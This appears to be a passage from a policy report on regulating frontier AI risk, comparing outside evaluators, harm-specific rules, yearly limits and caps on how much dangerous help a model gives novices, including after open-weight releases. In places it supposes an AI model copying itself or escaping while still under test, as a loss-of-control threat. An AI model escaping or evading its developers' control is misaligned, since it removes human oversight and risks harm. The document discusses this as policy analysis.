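- Anthropic's rewritten policy provides for outside experts to review its Risk Reports. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* quotes the requirement that they be "free of major conflicts of interest".
- Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in September that independent evaluators work inside AI companies. According to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, they would have access similar to an employee's to internal systems, training and safety practices.
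- The White House and leading developers agreed on a voluntary commitment that includes an external auditor and an independent committee of each company's board, as Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* describes.

Embedded evaluators seem the most promising for this purpose. If the same organisation worked inside two rival companies, it could compare their models and safeguards without showing either company the other's secrets. Both companies would have to agree to this use of their information, and the more careless one would have little reason to agree.

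The auditor in the White House commitment has the narrower task of checking that a company has adequate internal controls and a team to carry them out. That wouldn't cover a claim about another company's model. The Cato Institute also sees an advantage in letting companies choose their own auditors without government licensing. This flexibility is riskier when a company wants permission to relax its safeguards, because it could look for an auditor likely to agree. The commitment may still have some force, since the Federal Trade Commission might act against a company that broke a public promise.

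An outside check on a comparison achieves little if nobody can act on a bad result. The Future of Life Institute found it unclear which body inside Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of the company's executives. If an outside evaluator concluded that a comparison was wrong, either a regulator would need the power to refuse permission or an internal body would need the power to stop the release.

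### Separate rules for separate harms

A single rule for all competitor baselines would be too strict for some harms and too lax for others. Relaxing safeguards is easiest to justify for model theft. If anyone can download a model that is more capable in every dangerous respect, a rule could let a developer reduce its protection against theft, but not against sabotage or a model that copies itself.

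For misuse, a rule could allow comparison only with open-weight models, which a developer can test thoroughly and nobody can withdraw. For accidents, it could forbid comparison with rivals' models. A ban would also make sense for loss of control, unless a developer could show that its precautions made almost no difference, which would itself be cause for alarm.

Huijts argues in *Pacing Frontier AI Models* that the EU AI Act generally doesn't cover internal research models or tests before a model goes on the market. A cap on loss-of-control risk that applied only at release would have the same gap, since a model could escape while its developer was still testing it.

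Separate rules need a ban on trading one harm against another. Ziosi and colleagues' paper on open problems leaves open whether a single unacceptable risk should make a whole AI model unacceptable. An unacceptable risk of catastrophic misuse should, because making a model safer against hacking doesn't protect anyone from a biological weapon.

### Limiting the speed

A limit on the yearly increase would only slow risk creep, but a cap could then stop it. If the whole industry could add no more than 3 percentage points a year, a novice's chance would take at least two years and eight months to rise from 2% to the cap of 10%.

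Deciding who may use the allowance is difficult. If the first developer to release can use all 3 points, companies have a new reason to release quickly. If each of five companies gets 3 points and measures its model against the latest release, the total could rise by 15 points in a year. A regulator could divide or auction the allowance, but would need to measure every developer's models in the same way.

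The closest current proposals concern the pace of AI research. In July 2026, over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, recommends that the government use its AI dialogue with China to develop joint guidelines on rapid growth in capabilities and prepare ways to verify them. A limit on how quickly novices gain dangerous help would be a different rule but would need much of the same measurement and verification.

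Developers might struggle to create such a limit by themselves. Holland & Knight, a law firm, warns that American courts could treat a joint slowdown as an agreement between competitors to restrict output or slow innovation. Existing legal protections only partly cover such agreements, so the firm stresses involving the government. Huijts thinks EU competition law may allow companies to discuss common safety standards if the standards don't hinder others from entering the market or expanding.

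A shared cap on dangerous help looks more like a safety standard than a slowdown does, because a company can meet it by adding safeguards and still sell as much as it likes. That should make the cap easier to defend, though an open-weight developer might argue that the cap shuts it out. Borak (2026) reports in *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI* that Google DeepMind and Anthropic favour standards that industry develops alongside government oversight, and that they say this could avoid a "race to the bottom".

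### What each design would permit

In the table, the careless rival is again at 15%, and the best model from anyone else is assumed to be at 8%. The step is 3 points, and the cap, where there is one, is 10%.

| Design | Highest success rate permitted | Closest proposal or practice | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison alone | 18% | Microsoft's use of current tools as a baseline | The most careless developer sets the limit |
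| Floor above the rival | Just under 15% | OpenAI's clause | The limit rises if the rival gets worse |
| Comparison that expires | 18%, then 11% once the rival fixes its model | The EU Code's six-month rule | Repeated tests, and no use after an open-weight release |
| Comparison with open-weight models only | 18% if the rival is open-weight, otherwise 11% | The EU Code's security exemption | One open release can raise the limit permanently |
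| Acceptable references only | 11% | The EU Code, French trams and ISO 14971 | Somebody has to judge every reference |
| Limit of 3 points a year from 8% | 11% this year | The Institute for Progress's work on pacing | Needs measurement across the industry |
| Cap, with comparison only below it | 10% | British nuclear safety | Somebody has to choose the number, and developers may settle just below it |

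Outside confirmation could accompany any of these designs. It affects the quality of the evidence but not the permitted level, so it is not listed separately.

### When the danger is already public

A firm cap looks hardest to defend after somebody has released a dangerous open-weight model, because it then seems to restrict only the people who obey it, without reducing the danger. Suppose anyone can download a model that gives a novice a 15% chance of success. A careful developer has a model that would also give 15% without safeguards, but 4% with them. The cap requires the developer to keep the safeguards and prevents it from publishing the model's weights. Attackers can use the open model anyway, and vaccine researchers whose requests are refused have to use it too or go without.

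The objection is correct that a cap can't recall a public model, but neither can relaxing the careful developer's safeguards. Relaxing them would leave two unguarded models at 15% instead of one, and the second would help attackers who wouldn't have switched to the first. Legitimate users would also benefit, but the developer can often serve them through vetted access and keep the cap for everyone else.

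A cap also doesn't usually force a careful developer to leave the market. In this example, the developer can still sell its model at 4%. It would have to stop only if no known safeguard could bring the model below the limit. That could happen if the model would be safe only with protection against state-backed thieves, or if nobody can reliably control it. A sufficiently capable open-weight model would justify an exception for the theft risk. But a model that nobody can control could still do harm by escaping, even if another company's model is already public, so the cap should hold there even if it stops the developer.

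The strongest reason to keep the cap even when a public model exceeds it is that otherwise one careless release would abolish it for everyone. The cap would never return, because nobody can withdraw the released model. Developers could go from 15% to 18%, and the next open-weight release could then bring the baseline to 18% as well. A company that published some models and sold others could even remove the cap on its commercial models by releasing an open one.

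If some exception is necessary for misuse, it could let developers match the public model but not exceed it. In the example, the limit for that one harm would rise to 15% after an independent body had confirmed that attackers could readily use the open model. Careless developers could still push the limit up, because another open release at 20% would raise it again. A safer procedure would keep the limit at 10% until a regulator had assessed whether defences had improved, decided to change the limit, and published its reasons. The regulator might reach the same figure, but the increase wouldn't be automatic.

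Another objection is that large American developers are asking for safety rules just as cheaper open-weight models, many of them Chinese, threaten their business. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute Europe thinks that many of their views on safety are genuine but that commercial considerations also matter a lot, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*. A cap low enough to prevent open-weight releases would protect these companies from competition. This is a good reason for somebody independent to choose the cap and publish the evidence for it, but it doesn't show that a dangerous model is safe to release.

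The same article cites an estimate by Mozilla that open-weight models were just over four months behind the leading closed American ones in September 2026. The estimate doesn't establish that the gap is the same for biology, but if it is, a closed model that exceeded 10% without its safeguards in January might have an open-weight equivalent by May. A cap that binds only some developers might therefore delay public access to the dangerous capability by a few months. Governments could use that time to strengthen defences and to seek agreement with the countries whose developers the cap doesn't cover.
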